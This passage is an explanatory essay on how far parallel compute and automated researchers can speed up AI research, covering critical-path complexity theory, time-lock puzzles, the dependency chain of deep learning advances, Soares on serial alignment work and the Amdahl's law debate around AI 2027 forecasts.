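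Zhang and colleagues normally have an agent called the Advisor assign each worker a different experiment. Without these assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature, and the teams made 10% to 84% less progress over the next 100 million tokens. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. In another system they examined, two agents wrote the same feature and got the same score. The two agents then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

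Agents also repeat each other's mistakes. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explore many versions of a program in separate branches. When the branches shared a list of known bugs, the rate of repeated encounters with those bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the number of runs good enough for a gold medal in the underlying competitions rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. The tasks were predictions from tables of data, and the language model was small.

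Filtering out duplicate experiments saves chip time. A 27-day campaign described in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) compared new proposals with one another and removed near-identical ones before they ran. But filtering can't add ideas that no agent had. In *TIDE* (2026), agents looked for problems in documents and code, and removing duplicates afterwards did not help because the agents had found only a couple of distinct problems between them.

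### When spare chips can buy time

A follow-up that turns out to be needed costs nothing extra, because the researcher would have run it anyway. She loses its cost only if the result makes it pointless. If the follow-up has a chance p of being needed, costs c and would save a week worth v, starting it early pays when

v > c × (1 − p)/p

The week has to be worth at least 43% of the cost of the run at p = 0.7, and at least three times the cost at p = 0.25.

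If chips would otherwise sit idle, c is close to zero and almost any plausible follow-up is worth starting. If other experiments are waiting, c includes the delay to them. Suppose a cluster can do 160 runs a week and many teams have five-choice projects. Working step by step, they finish eight projects a week, and each project takes five weeks. If they all bet on guesses that are right 70% of the time, each project takes 2.2 weeks, but the cluster completes only five a week. Finishing sooner may be worth the lower output for a project that others depend on, but not for 40 unrelated projects. Trying all 1,024 combinations for one project would keep the whole cluster busy for more than six weeks, which is longer than the five weeks needed to work step by step.

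In SkyPilot's test, the chips cost roughly $260 and the agent $9. Faster and more numerous AI researchers would make chips scarcer, because they would have more experiments ready to run. But with better judgement they would also waste less compute, because the follow-ups they started early would more often turn out to be needed and they would run fewer duplicates. So speculative follow-ups will probably remain cheap for five-minute runs on single chips, while week-long ones on a busy cluster will have to compete with other experiments for chips. A training run that uses all of a company's chips leaves none for a speculative follow-up.

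## What complexity theory says about computations that must run in sequence

Like a research project, a computation has a critical path, which is its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Computer scientists call the number of steps on this path the span, and the total number of steps in the computation the work.

Suppose a research programme consists of 1,000 runs of a week each, and the longest chain of dependent runs has 20 of them. Its work is 1,000 run-weeks and its span is 20 weeks. With p runs going at a time, it takes at least 1,000/p weeks and at least 20. In 1974, the mathematician Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, showed that it need not take much longer than that:

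time ≤ work/p + span

To see why, sort the runs into 20 stages so that each run depends only on earlier stages. A stage with s runs takes s/p weeks, rounded up. Rounding adds less than a week per stage, so less than 20 weeks in total.

| Runs at a time | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 50 | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 200 | 20 weeks | 25 weeks |
| 1,000 | 20 weeks | 21 weeks |

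The work divided by the span, here 50, is roughly the number of parallel runs the programme can use effectively. Going from 10 to 50 parallel runs saves at least 60 weeks, while going from 200 to 1,000 saves at most five.

### The same answer by a shorter chain

The span depends on the procedure, and another procedure may reach the same answer with a shorter chain. For example, evaluating a nested expression such as a + b × (c + d × (e + …)) with 1,000 different variables takes 999 operations in a row when working from the innermost bracket outwards. Brent proved that with enough processors, it can be done in about 40 steps.

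His method cuts the expression into an inner part X and an outer part. The whole expression equals (A × X + B)/(C × X + D), where A, B, C and D don't depend on X. Some processors can therefore calculate these four numbers while others calculate X, and both groups cut up their own parts in the same way. The method can increase the total number of operations up to tenfold.

Four numbers cover every value X might take, so the outer group doesn't have to wait. A researcher who prepares follow-ups before a result arrives is trying something similar, but she usually needs a separate run for each possible result.

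### Problems that seem to need a long chain

Some problems can be solved much faster with enough processors. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, give the example of sorting. A million processors can sort 1,000 different numbers by comparing every pair at once. Each number's place in the order depends on how many others it is larger than. Counting these means adding up 1,000 comparison results, each recorded as a one or a zero, which takes ten rounds of adding in pairs.

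Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NC, short for "Nick's class", after Nick Pippenger, who studied it in the 1970s. A problem of size n belongs to NC if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of n. The larger class P contains every problem that a single processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

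The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside NC is evaluating a logic circuit, which means finding the circuit's final output for given inputs. A circuit is made of gates that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. An AND gate, for instance, outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. One processor can easily evaluate a circuit by going through the gates in order, but nobody has found a way to do it much faster for every circuit with long chains of gates.

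Brent's method doesn't solve this, because a gate can feed its output to several later gates. Writing the circuit as an ordinary expression requires copying every shared part each time it is used. If each level uses the result of the level below twice, 40 levels expand into about a trillion copies of the lowest one.

In 1975, Richard Ladner showed that circuit evaluation is P-complete. This means it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can translate any other problem in P into it. A fast parallel way to evaluate circuits would therefore put all of P into NC.

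Nobody has proved that P-complete problems cannot be solved quickly in parallel. Greenlaw and colleagues write that "we know of no provably inherently sequential problem". The evidence that P-complete problems have no fast parallel methods is that many people have looked for them and failed.

Even a proof would not rule out large speed-ups. If a parallel method cut the number of steps from n to the square root of n, a computation of a million steps would take a thousand, but the method would still be too slow for NC. These classes also describe the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases that come up in practice may be easier.

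### The 35-year puzzle

Cryptographers have found a use for computations that extra computers don't seem to shorten. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. Making the reader guess a short key would not work, because a thousand computers can try keys a thousand times as fast as one.

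They chose repeated squaring instead. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number n, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on. The last remainder unlocks the message. With n = 253 and a starting number of 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81 and 236. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits.

The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut because she made n by multiplying two secret primes, in this case 11 and 23. Anyone who knows the primes can replace any number of squarings by raising 2 to a single exponent below (11 − 1) × (23 − 1), or 220, which takes a dozen or so multiplications. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one by one. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to parallelise them, apart from small savings within each squaring, but they did not prove that none exists.

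In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings to guard a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The puzzle was supposed to last 35 years, and Rivest recalls how he chose the number of squarings in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer of the time could do an estimated 3,000 squarings a second, so it would have needed about 850 years to solve the puzzle. But he assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, so a computer in 2019 should have been about 22 times as fast as one in 1999.

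Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019 after three years and three months of computation (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). He used a single processor core, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. He must have averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times Rivest's figure for 1999. Software probably accounts for part of the increase, because Rivest's estimate was for a Java program, while Fabrot used a library specialised in arithmetic with large numbers (Hackaday 2019, *MIT Cryptographers Are No Match For A Determined Belgian*).

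A second team started some three years after Fabrot but finished only 25 days after him. It needed only two months because it used a chip whose circuits can be configured for one task, which made each squaring about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's. Sevilla and colleagues' argument against very long training runs rests on the same effect, in which faster hardware makes up for most of a late start.

Both solvers had to do all 80 trillion squarings in sequence. A thousand more processors like Fabrot's would have saved him almost no time, but a faster circuit would have saved him three years. The span sets how many steps must run in sequence, but each step can still be made faster. A chain of 20 week-long runs takes 20 weeks on any number of chips, but if better software or faster chips cut each run to a day, the chain takes 20 days.

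Rivest has since set a new puzzle with 2^56 squarings, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). That is about 900 times as many as in the first puzzle, and the numbers being squared are longer. At the second team's speed, the new puzzle would take at least 150 years. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected time of 15 years or more, which allows for much faster hardware.

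### When more questions per round don't help

Mathematicians have proved that extra parallel queries barely help in finding the lowest point of a convex function (one shaped like a bowl, with no false valleys) in a space of d dimensions. The algorithm starts with no information about the function. In each round it can query the function's value and gradient at any number of points up to some power of d, and it receives the answers before the next round.

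Arkadi Nemirovski first studied this question in 1994. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain and strengthen his construction in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*. The function contains N hidden directions at right angles to one another, and the algorithm has to move against all of them to reach a low enough value. The gradient at any point reveals only the direction that contributes most to the function's value there.

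In a space with very many dimensions, a guessed point is almost certain to lie nearly at right angles to every direction the algorithm hasn't found yet. Those directions would then contribute almost equally, so Nemirovski gave each one a slightly larger penalty than the one before, which makes the algorithm find them in a fixed order. It learns at most one new direction per round, however many points it tries, so finding all N takes about N rounds.

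Balkanski (2018) used this argument in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* to show that parallel queries don't help for up to about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit to about √d rounds by adding a second function that hides the directions from queries far from the centre. Up to that limit, ordinary gradient descent with one query per round is about as good as any parallel method.

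Beyond √d rounds, parallel queries do help. In a million dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms, getting within 0.1 of the lowest value takes about 100 rounds with or without parallel queries. Getting within 0.0001 takes about a million rounds with one query at a time, and about 46,000 with the parallel method that Bubeck and colleagues propose, but that method needs trillions of times as many queries in total.

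These results could be proved because they count queries to an unknown function instead of steps of calculation. The evidence about P-complete problems falls short of proof. Counting queries also limits what the results imply for AI. A neural network's loss is not convex, and nobody designed it to hide directions from an algorithm. An algorithm that could predict even a few of the hidden directions would need fewer rounds, and researchers usually start with some idea of what an experiment will show.

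### Deeper and wider computation in AI models

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies complexity theory to AI models. It argues that for many important problems, including reasoning and planning, adding parallel computation is not enough and models need more steps in sequence. The paper uses Sudoku as a comparison, since many squares in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, while each square in a hard puzzle depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

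A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. It can do more steps by writing out its reasoning, because each new token can build on the ones before. In experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, longer chains of reasoning scored better on mathematics benchmarks than a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In another of these experiments, a network that controlled a simulated humanoid did better with twice as many layers than with layers 16 times as wide.

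If the hypothesis is right, the thinking in AI research has its own span. Suppose an AI system needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning to understand a bug, each building on earlier ones, and produces 100 tokens a second. The reasoning takes about 17 minutes, and a million copies working on the same bug would not finish sooner unless one of them found a shorter chain of reasoning. Running the model on faster chips would help, so serial speed matters more here than parallel labour. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes repeatedly improving code and fixing bugs as serial work of this kind, but doesn't prove that either must be serial.

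The theory behind the hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are not in NC. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theory covers only worst cases, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough in practice. Their comparison with majority voting is fairly weak evidence against parallel work in general, because the voters never share what they find. When Cai and colleagues let parallel agents continue from the best agent's files, the agents did better than one long run on the same budget.

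### How far the analogy with research goes

Research resembles repeated squaring when each result determines the next question. If a large model fails in an unexpected way, its developers have to find out what went wrong before they can design a fix, and test the fix before they can build on it.

But the puzzle is an extreme case, because an approximate answer is worthless. An error in one squaring makes all the later ones wrong. Researchers often need much less than an exact answer. Finding the exact final parameters of a training run probably requires doing the run, but a researcher choosing between two designs only needs to know which will have the lower loss, and she can often predict this from a curve fitted to small runs. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic, where checking whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors.

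Researchers can also change the problem, as Greenlaw and colleagues advise programmers to do when part of a task turns out to be P-complete. For example, working out how much a network of pipes can carry is P-complete, while pairing off as many compatible partners as possible has a fast parallel method that uses random choices. A programmer who can describe a task as either problem should choose the pairing. An AI company that wants cheaper training has even more freedom, since it can work on the optimiser, the data or the chips, and put off whichever line of work has the longest chain of sequential steps.

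Sometimes a new theory lets researchers skip most of a chain of steps, much as knowing the secret primes does for the person who sets the puzzle. Yang, Hu and colleagues' method for copying settings from a small model to a large one made a series of full-size tuning runs unnecessary. A company has less freedom to avoid the chain when it needs one particular answer, such as whether the model it has just trained is safe to release.

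The biggest difference between research and a circuit is that a circuit's gates are all known in advance, but the experiments a discovery will require are not. Brent's bound still partly applies, because a team can stay within it without knowing the whole plan, as long as it never leaves chips idle when a necessary run is ready to start. But the team has to recognise which runs are necessary, and if it can run 1,000 experiments at a time, many of them will probably lead nowhere.

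Nobody can calculate the span beforehand either, because unexpected failures can lengthen the chain and a better idea can shorten it. A complete history of which discoveries relied on which would give only the length of the route people took, and there may have been a shorter one. The 20-week minimum in the example therefore applies to only one plan. With enough chips, a team that found another plan whose longest chain had 12 runs could finish in 12 weeks.

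## Chains of dependence behind major deep learning advances

Histories of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, usually present it as a sequence. Researchers learned to train deep networks, used them to recognise images, made them deeper, invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), trained it on huge amounts of text, and then refined the result with human feedback and reinforcement learning. A larger workforce could have reached the last step much sooner only if some steps did not need the one before, so that people could have worked on them at the same time.

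Suppose a field needs twelve advances, and each takes one worker a month. One worker would finish in a year. With unlimited workers, the time depends only on the project's span, which is the length of the longest chain in which each advance builds on the one before.

| Longest chain | Time with unlimited workers | Speed-up over one worker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 advances | 4 months | 3 |
| 6 advances | 6 months | 2 |
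| 10 advances | 10 months | 1.2 |
| 12 advances | 12 months | 1 |

If the longest chain has ten advances, three workers are always enough, and a million more would save nothing.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which examines how one could tell that a crash programme would be enough to build human-level AI, applies the same reasoning to money. A project with several possible ways around an obstacle can fund them all at once, and it survives if some fail. Money helps much less when people have to solve problems in a fixed order.

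### From deep networks to reasoning models

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained a deep network one layer at a time, without labels, before adjusting the whole network together. Six years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet skipped the layer-by-layer stage, so the 2006 result probably helped mainly by persuading people that deep networks were worth the effort. AlexNet's basic design and training method dated from the 1980s, but it needed 1.2 million labelled images and five or six days of training on two graphics chips.

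The next advance depended more clearly on earlier work. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. Nobody would have run into this problem without first training fairly deep networks. The team added residual connections, which carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. This let them train a network with 152 layers.

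*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has a residual connection around every sublayer. But the transformer's central idea, attention, came from machine translation research, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had introduced it in 2014. The larger of the two original transformer models trained in three and a half days on eight chips, so a lack of large computers was not the obstacle.

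A year later OpenAI trained the first GPT, a transformer that learned from a large body of text before its developers adapted it to particular tasks. This pretraining did not require a transformer. Dai and Le had tried it in 2015 with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and two other groups got good results with LSTMs in early 2018. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, needed far more computing power and a design that could use it well.

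Training on human feedback started outside this sequence. In 2017, researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with no language model involved. The method did depend on a pretrained model when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3.

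OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning. Training on human feedback was developed earlier, but o1 may not have depended on it. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which started directly from a pretrained model and learned to reason from automatically checked answers. The pretrained model was essential, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves a problem.

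The longest chain of dependent steps among these seven advances has five: AlexNet, residual connections, the transformer, large pretrained models, and either human feedback or reasoning. If each advance had taken equally long, unlimited workers would have finished all seven 1.4 times as fast as one worker going in order. But the link from residual connections to the transformer is debatable. The original transformer had only six layers each in its encoder and decoder, and the LSTM already had a similar way of carrying information past a step. Without that link, the longest chain has three advances and the speed-up is 2.3 times. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgement about one link, and it leaves out hundreds of smaller advances.

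### Advances that pay off only at scale

Some advances have to wait for bigger computers rather than another idea. Josephson (2025) argues that this was true of the most important advances in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter. The article is based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study that Josephson worked on.

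The study distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of any size, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the older method would need to reach the same loss. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5 on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Earlier research puts the gain from the transformer, which the study counts as compute-dependent, at 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, and concludes that companies needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate the best ideas.

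A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objects that the history shows the opposite. Its three largest advances are:

- the transformer
- mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts
- multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs

The commenter estimates that researchers first found all three in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, which is roughly an hour on one H100 chip and about one ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run in 2025. The commenter also points out that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent technique in the study's own experiments. It did not lower the loss there, but its purpose is to make models cheaper to run, which the experiments did not measure.

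The commenter seems right that the study does not show researchers needed large experiments to find these ideas. An advance that grows more valuable with scale can still be visible in a small run, or predictable from several. But as the commenter concedes, the three examples may be unusually easy to spot because they are so large. The techniques that companies now keep secret may be harder to predict.

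Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised the related objection that algorithmic progress has not slowed, although few organisations can afford experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would be enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances without a full-size run.

### Gundlach and colleagues on the LSTM and the transformer

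In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gain from an advance changes with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four improvements that came after 2017.

In the scaling laws fitted to each design, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for the retro one and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as training gets larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach one fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the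 LSTM's computation nearly doubles the modern transformer's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and split the total gain since the LSTM into three factors:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
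| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with computation. The second replaced a 2020 rule that made models too big for the amount of text they trained on. That rule was wrong partly because it came from small experiments, so larger experiments probably did matter for this advance.

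These results suggest that the chain behind progress in pretraining contained few large advances. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been a single idea that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For the same series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

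The total is very uncertain. If the gap between the exponents for the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, though the two large changes would still account for most of it. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, objects to extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude from such small experiments. He also thinks the study neglects better data, which may explain much of the progress. In the year before he wrote, models had improved without much growth in training computation, and that improvement is hard to attribute to advances that need scale. Ho still considers scale-dependence an important part of the explanation.

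Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may understate how much the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain, but other research puts the gain at 7 or 20 times and finds that it grows with scale. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the scale companies used. With computation frozen at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

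Advances that become more valuable with bigger computers also become easier to find. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, instead of 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it. So finding an idea a few years late need not delay later advances by as many years. But if the supply of chips stops growing, advances that need more computation stay out of reach, however many researchers look for them.

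### How long the ingredients lay unused

One way to look for slack in the historical chain is to measure how long each advance took after its last important ingredient became available.

| Advance | Last important ingredient | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | The ImageNet collection of labelled images, June 2009 | About 3 years |
| Residual connections, December 2015 | Batch normalisation, February 2015 | 10 months |
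| Transformer, June 2017 | Layer normalisation, July 2016 | 11 months |
| First GPT, June 2018 | Transformer, June 2017 | 12 months |
| Human feedback on GPT-3, March 2022 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 22 months |

(The two kinds of normalisation keep the values inside a network in a range that suits training.)

These delays add up to between seven and eight years. Some of that time went into building and testing each advance, but faster researchers could probably have saved a good part of the total. They could have saved much less of the time that passed while chips improved. Convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet, had existed for over twenty years by 2012, but for most of that time neither the chips nor the labelled images were good enough.

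Some ideas went unused for years. Three years passed between Dai and Le's pretrained LSTMs and the wave of pretrained models in 2018. In a smaller example, the eleventh record in the NanoGPT speedrun, set in 2024, adapted a pattern of connections from U-Net, a 2015 image network. METR classifies this as an adaptation of existing work rather than an invention. It could have come much earlier in the contest, so the order of the records is weak evidence of which ones depended on others.

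Simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem that an advance could have come sooner. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, which let information bypass layers, a few months before Microsoft researchers published residual connections, which do the same. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described its own reasoning model in the same week as DeepSeek. These cases show that no single team was indispensable. But when several teams make the same advance at about the same time, the most likely reason is that something they all needed had only recently become available, and more teams would not have made it available sooner.

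The best evidence for a deep chain comes from ideas that did not work until something else was in place. Very deep networks trained badly until researchers added residual connections. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training, like training on human feedback, would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. People could have had these ideas earlier, and partly did, but they needed larger models to show that the ideas were worth using. Conversely, many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

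Trammell has proposed a more systematic test, in a paper that *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* quotes. The test would measure how a long series of improvements, such as the speedrun records, interact. People could have found the improvements simultaneously if each works about equally well without the others, but probably only in sequence if they work much better together.

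Multiplying the separate gains of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested predicts a total gain of 21.7 over the LSTM at small scale, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. The improvements overlapped instead of reinforcing one another, which by Trammell's test points to a wide graph. However, the experiments covered only changes that had already proved useful and that the team could test separately. Some of them are also changes to the transformer, so nobody could have tried them before the transformer existed.

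### Why history overstates necessity

Residual connections were available and worked well, so the transformer's inventors used them. Without them, the team might have found another way to train a stack of layers, but nobody needed to look for one. Later researchers improved the design with residual connections, so alternatives had little chance to catch up.

A method that seems essential can later become unnecessary. For a few years, the 2006 method of training one layer at a time seemed to be the way to train deep networks, but then better starting values, simpler processing units and more data removed the need for it. Something similar may be happening with optimisers. Researchers long thought that transformers needed Adam and trained poorly with the older stochastic gradient descent, but according to research cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the gap is very small with the right settings.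 Gundlach and colleagues also found very little research on scaling up LSTMs, and admit that much better settings might narrow the transformer's lead over them.

The way the examples were selected also exaggerates how necessary each step was. Tracing what o1 used will lead back to AlexNet, because every invention uses earlier ones. Showing that a step was necessary requires evidence that serious attempts without it failed. Such evidence exists for residual connections, at least in very deep networks, but for most links the only evidence is the order of events.

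Hindsight can also make a chain look too short. The transformer combined attention and residual connections, both of which had been published by early 2016, but researchers at the time did not know which of hundreds of published ideas to combine. Some of what they learned from failed experiments never appeared in a paper, and the actual chain probably included many such lessons.

### Soares on serial research in alignment

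The shape of the graph may differ between kinds of AI research. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes a lot of work that adding people cannot speed up. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was replying to researchers who defend work that advances AI capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

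He imagines that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer would then be fatal, even if it completed all 900 person-years of parallel work, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year pieces.

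Soares thinks many people could study an AI system's behaviour at once, but that finding the right concepts is more serial, and he compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity. He argues that fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of intense effort at the end would not be enough.

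The comparison with capabilities research is mostly implicit in Soares's note, and one commenter asks for it directly. If building AGI also requires long serial work, people who speed up only the parallel parts do not bring AGI closer. His argument therefore holds only if capabilities research has a shorter serial chain, or if the researchers he criticises are shortening that chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, had made the comparison earlier. A discussion titled *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* refers to his version and to an interview in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, appears to reject it.

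Other commenters question whether alignment is so serial. One notes that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering can absorb many more people, as it has in wartime. A defender of Soares's view answers that researchers are still working out how to do alignment even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers can help only after that. Another commenter suggests that a practical craft without a full theory might keep each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next. The two sides disagree mainly about whether alignment needs a theory. Soares made up the numbers in the toy model, so they cannot settle the question.

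A further objection is that nobody knows in advance which work is serial. Parallel experiments may reveal which theoretical question matters, or remove the need to answer it. Some alignment research also depends on progress in capabilities. For example, one commenter says that people can interpret what many parts of a large image network detect, but not what the parts of a very small one do. In such cases, slowing capabilities research also delays alignment research.

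Soares's serial years also differ from a training run because people spend most of them thinking. An AI system that could do the same work 30 times faster would finish a 25-year piece in ten months. It would have to be good at inventing concepts, the area where AI systems have so far shown the least ability, and people would have to trust its conclusions about how to control AI. If progress required a new generation with a fresh perspective, people would wait for a new model to be trained instead of a new researcher to be educated, and three generations could take as little time as three training runs.

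## Does Amdahl's law cap the speed-up from automated AI research?

Much of the debate about Amdahl's law and AI research concerns AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. One of its supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how soon superintelligence would follow if AI matched the best human coders in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long people would need for each stage without help from AI and without more computing power for training, then shortened these times by a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a week of research with AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without it.

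| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Largest share of work left at human speed | Share of a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 20% | 10 weeks |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4% | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% | 1 day |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | 0.05% | 1 hour |

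The last two columns apply Amdahl's law. Research can go 250 times faster only if at most 0.4% of the work stays at its original speed. If exactly 0.4% does, the rest must take no time at all. By the forecast's medians, people would need more than a century to get from superhuman coders to superintelligence, while AI systems would need about a year. These guesses are very uncertain. The 80% range for the 95-year stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The forecasters published a revised model in December 2025.

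### Newman's objection and the replies

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, also from April 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman objected that these multipliers leave no room for any activity that turns out to be hard to speed up. Building a new model includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking how the model feels to use. In his experience, Amdahl's law often becomes a problem even when engineers are only trying to make a system twice as fast.

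In the discussion that followed, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no help with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already take this into account. A superhuman AI researcher has to do everything the best human researchers do, including any task that would otherwise hold up the work. If one necessary skill takes ten extra years to automate, the milestone comes ten years later, but the multiplier at the milestone stays the same.

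Another reply revised the arithmetic of the 200 activities. By definition, the AI researchers also work 30 times faster than people. Even if they are only as good as people at the last ten activities, they finish those 30 times faster too, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed is useless when the output is bad. A large team that quickly chooses poor experiments may be worth very little. That is true, but a team like that would not yet have reached the milestone.

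In a follow-up post, Newman said he no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress after each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of building models was outside that job. Under a broader definition that included this work, he thought the milestones might take longer to reach.

He still found the highest multipliers hard to believe, though he allowed that his intuition might be wrong. He did not know how fast AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. He also questioned whether such speed-ups were possible with a nearly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts, and he wanted somebody to list everything that goes into building a model. Epoch AI has since partly done this with an inventory of more than sixty research tasks.

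Greenblatt's reply applies to the work that AI systems do, but not to waiting for a training run, which nobody can do better. Kokotajlo and Lifland explicitly exclude delays from experiments when they define how fast an AI researcher is. A commenter on Newman's post illustrated the difference with pure mathematics. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians thought 1,000 times faster, mathematics would presumably advance more than 1,000 times faster, even though it also consists of many different activities. So an argument that AI research would speed up much less has to rest on experiments. If the 1% in Newman's example is time spent waiting for runs that nobody can shorten or skip, the speed-up is again capped at 100 times.

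### How the forecasters allowed for waiting

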